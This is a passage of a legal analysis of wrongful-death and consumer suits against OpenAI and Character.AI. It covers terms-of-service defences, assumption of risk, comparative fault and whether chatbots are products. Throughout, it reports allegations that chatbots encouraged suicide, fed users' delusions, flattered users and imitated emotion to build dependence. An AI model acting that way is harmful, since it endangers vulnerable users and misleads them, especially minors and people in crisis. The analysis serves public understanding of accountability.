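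OpenAI denies responsibility. Its formal answer, which Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes, attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company relied on several of its rules:

- Users under 18 need a parent's permission.
- Nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
- Nobody may bypass its safeguards.
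- Users agree not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth or factual information.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it, and that people around him had failed to respond to signs of distress. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam, whom it faulted for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

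Some of the rules support the defence better than others. The requirement of a parent's permission may show that Adam shouldn't have had an account, but it also makes it harder to hold him to the rest of the agreement. If OpenAI believed that a 16-year-old couldn't decide alone to use ChatGPT, it can't easily argue that he could accept the risks alone. The rule also did nothing to keep him out, because in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was still months from introducing age prediction.

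The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm undermines the claim that such use was unforeseeable, because a company has to anticipate a use to forbid it. People also break this kind of rule because they are ill, and a suicidal boy doesn't choose to violate a contract the way someone who shares a password does.

The clause about a sole source of truth tells users to check facts elsewhere, which would be useful advice for the girl with the rash. But the Raines' main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged their son, not that it gave him false information, and checking facts elsewhere doesn't address encouragement.

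OpenAI's best point is probably that ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam to help. If the company's account of the logs is accurate, a jury could conclude that these referrals served as warnings and that Adam ignored them. The family can answer with OpenAI's admission, published on the day they sued, that ChatGPT's safeguards can degrade in long conversations. A hundred referrals would be a weak safeguard if many more replies worked against them. The pleadings can't settle this, because the answer depends on the full conversations.

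### What it takes to assume a risk

Defendants in injury cases have long argued that the injured person accepted the danger. This defence, called assumption of risk, has several forms with different requirements.

An express assumption of risk is a written release, such as the form a climber signs before using a climbing wall. A provider seeks the same result when it states that customers use its service solely at their own risk. A minor who signs such a release can usually disaffirm it. American states differ on whether a parent can sign one for a child. A California appeals court upheld a parent's release in Hohe v. San Diego Unified School District (1990), and a Texas appeals court refused to uphold one in Munoz v. II Jaz (1993).

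Even California limits what a parent's release can cover. In City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court (2007), a mother had signed a release so that her 14-year-old daughter, who had developmental disabilities, could attend a city summer camp, where the girl drowned. The California Supreme Court held that the release couldn't protect the city from liability for gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. A parent's signature therefore covers ordinary negligence at most. New York goes further and voids such waivers altogether for violations of its Article 48.

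Implied assumption of risk doesn't require a document. The defendant has to show that the person knew of the particular danger, understood how serious it was and freely chose to face it. These elements are nearly the same as those of informed consent, so people who can't give informed consent can't assume the risk either. Someone who has never heard that safeguards can weaken in a long conversation can't have assumed that risk, whether he is 16 or an adult.

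In Knight v. Jewett (1992), which arose from a game of touch football, the California Supreme Court held that players owe each other no duty to remove the risks inherent in the sport, though they must not increase them. An AI provider might argue that errors are inherent in chatbots, as collisions are in football. This argument has some force for an unintended error about a medicine, but little for a character that acts hurt when a child wants to log off, because the company could remove that behavior.

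### Dividing the fault

Most states now deal with an injured person's own carelessness through comparative fault, in which the jury assigns each side a percentage of the fault and the court reduces the damages accordingly. If a jury values a user's injury at $1,000,000 and assigns him 20 percent of the fault, he receives $800,000. At 60 percent, he receives $400,000 in California but nothing in Texas, which bars recovery by anyone who is more than half responsible. California applies the same method to strict product liability, so a user's conduct can reduce the award even if the design was defective.

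Comparative fault suits these cases better than an all-or-nothing rule, since a user may have ignored good warnings on a badly designed product. Under comparative fault, a user's violation of the terms of service is evidence of carelessness that the jury can weigh against everything the company did, but it doesn't end the case.

The law lowers the standard for children. Juries compare a minor with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and in California a child under five can't be at fault. A nine-year-old who believes an assistant's answer about his rash has probably behaved as most nine-year-olds would, so he should bear no blame. A calm 16-year-old who ignores a clear instruction to see a doctor might bear some. His lawyer could cite the research on adolescents' self-restraint to argue that a careful 16-year-old, when frightened and alone, is less careful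 than an adult.

Adults in a crisis get less certain protection. Courts traditionally hold a person with a mental illness to the standard of a reasonable healthy adult when that person has injured someone else. Many courts are more lenient when the ill person is suing, and consider what that person was capable of. In Cowan v. Doering (1988), New Jersey's supreme court went further and held that a hospital couldn't count a suicidal patient's self-harm against her when its staff had a duty to prevent it.

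A chatbot provider will say that it is not a hospital. OpenAI has already argued, in suits by victims of a school shooting in Canada, that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist with a duty to protect other people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Providers are not hospitals or therapists, but one that builds crisis detection, routes distressed users to a special model and employs staff to review alerts has taken on part of those users' care. The more it does, the harder it becomes to treat a user's self-harm as purely the user's own fault. This could discourage companies from adding safeguards, so a sensible court would ask whether they did the work carefully and would not penalise them for starting it.

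Suicide also complicates causation. Courts once treated it as an independent act that broke the link between a defendant's wrong and the death, but many now make exceptions. In California, Tate v. Canonica (1960) allows liability where the wrong caused a mental condition in which the person couldn't control the suicidal impulse. Families in the chatbot cases therefore try to show that the product worsened the person's state of mind and didn't merely fail to notice it.

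An existing illness doesn't excuse the company, because a defendant is generally responsible for the harm it causes even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable. But if a man was already severely ill, the jury has to decide how much worse the conversations made him, and the medical records may not show that.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

A chatbot's design is easier to challenge if the law treats the chatbot as a product. In a strict liability claim, the family has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the company was careless. If the chatbot is a service, the family normally has to prove negligence, so the case depends largely on what the company decided and what it knew at the time. The rule that a warning can't replace a reasonable safer design also comes from product law, although a jury in a negligence case could reason the same way.

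The main ruling so far came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, which is unrelated to the Garcias' suit against Roblox. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem human and to make young users dependent on them.

In her order of May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI is a product for Garcia's claims to the extent that they arise from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Commentators disagree about what she held. Some omit this limit and report that the court declared chatbots to be products, while others incorrectly report that it decided nothing.

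The order was also a procedural ruling, in which Judge Conway had to assume that the allegations were true and decided only which claims could go ahead. She let most of them proceed, including product liability and negligence, and dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

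An age check, a time limit and a button for reporting abuse are clearly part of an app's design, while a character's opinion about politics is clearly expression. Flattery is harder to classify. Users read it as words, but it comes from training choices that shape millions of replies, and a company can measure and change it whatever any particular reply is about. That makes it seem closer to a design defect. A single false statement about a medicine is closer to expression, unless the family can show that a feasible change would have prevented errors of that kind.

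No court will resolve these questions for Garcia. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and others that families had brought in Texas, Colorado and New York, on terms they didn't disclose. A settlement isn't an admission or a finding of liability. The settlement also means no appeals court will review the order, so judges elsewhere may follow or ignore it.

In the Canadian shooting cases, Infobae reports, OpenAI told a federal court in California in November 2026 that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a static, tangible product, and that the First Amendment protects its conversations. The argument about tangibility is weaker than it sounds, because Judge Conway's approach focuses on the feature that allegedly caused the harm, and a missing age check can endanger a child whether the software is on a disc or a server.

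Companies also improve their products after someone is harmed, as OpenAI did when it added parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Families see this as proof that a safer design was possible all along. Federal courts don't let them use later improvements to prove a defect or negligence, because that could discourage companies from making repairs. Families can use the improvements if the company denies that the change was feasible. California's rule is less restrictive in strict liability cases, so the dispute over whether chatbots are products also affects what evidence families can use.

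### The cases against OpenAI

Most of the pending litigation now concerns ChatGPT. The table gives the allegations and the procedural position separately.

| Suits against OpenAI | Main allegation | Procedural position |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated California cases, including Raine | ChatGPT reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts | A judge granted coordination in February 2026 |
| Soelberg estate, federal court | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | A judge refused in April 2026 to put the case on hold |
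| Canadian school shooting, 41 suits | OpenAI should have alerted the police to a user who later killed eight people | OpenAI asked for dismissal in November 2026 |
| Florida and eight other states | OpenAI misled consumers about safety and exposed children to harm | Filed in June and October 2026 |
| Class action over children's data | OpenAI wrongly acquired data from children | Filed in October 2026 |

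The California cases form Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which puts similar suits from several counties before one court so that it can handle their shared questions once. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December.

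Not all of the original 12 suits are wrongful death suits, although MLex calls them that. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which discusses eight cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, and only two of the eight involve minors.

In coordinating the cases, a judge has so far decided only where they will be heard. Some commentary overstates the significance of this step. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) presents the proceeding as the case that will rewrite product liability law for AI, which it may eventually do. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) gives the cases the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its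 *Case Update* that the court found common questions of law and fact in suits over GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

The newer suits include users whose acceptance of the terms would be doubtful for different reasons. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the claim of Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide. Habib says conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to end his life. Contract law makes allowance for the boy's age but much less for the man's mania, even though mania is at least as good a reason to doubt acceptance.

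The Soelberg suits test how far any user's acceptance of terms of service can extend. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune (2025)). Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit in federal court about three weeks later. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the state case later joined the coordinated proceeding.

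OpenAI can argue that Soelberg accepted its terms and misused the product. It can't argue the same about his mother, whose estate is suing over harm that allegedly came through his conversations. A user can accept a risk to himself, at least when he is well, but he has no authority to accept one for someone else. OpenAI can still argue that Soelberg alone was responsible for killing her, but that is a dispute about causation, which the notices he saw can't settle.

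Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue alongside the state case. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one because the claims weren't similar enough. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

### State attorneys general and the class action over data

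On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued earlier, so courts in nine states will now consider many of the same claims at the same time.

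The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without good grounds that its products were safe, particularly to parents. They cite encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and the reinforcement of delusions, and they describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to build dependence. They also point to the ages of 12 and 13 that the company gave for its app. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds a claim of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety, and notes that the allegations have not been proven in court.

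Suits brought by states avoid most of the difficulties that families face. A state hasn't accepted the terms of service, and the US Supreme Court held in EEOC v. Waffle House (2002) that a public agency isn't bound by an arbitration agreement it never joined. If a state can prove that OpenAI's statements misled consumers, it may be able to obtain penalties and court orders without proving exactly what caused one person's death. The user's own fault also matters less when the case concerns what the company told all consumers.

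Because of the state suits, a provider also has to explain how it can tell parents that its assistant is suitable for a 13-year-old and tell a court that the 16-year-old used it at his own risk. It could respond by making fewer promises and adding more warnings, without changing the product. The states seem to have anticipated this, because they also want court orders that change how ChatGPT deals with young users. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, therefore read the suits as using consumer law to challenge the product's design.

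OpenAI says that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that no system is perfect (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). Some of the incidents may predate the teen version OpenAI launched in August 2026. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports the states' reply that extra safeguards don't establish that ChatGPT is now safe enough. Both statements can be correct. The improvements bear mainly on what a court should order from now on, and much less on whether OpenAI's earlier safety claims were true when it made them.

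The states also accuse OpenAI of taking children's data without proper consent and without doing enough to find out which users were children. A mother and her two children made a similar claim the day before, in a proposed class action in federal court in California. A judge has to approve the class before they can represent other families. The Roblox case was also about data, and it went to arbitration largely because the parents had opened accounts. If the mother has her own ChatGPT account, OpenAI may look first at the terms she agreed to when she created it.
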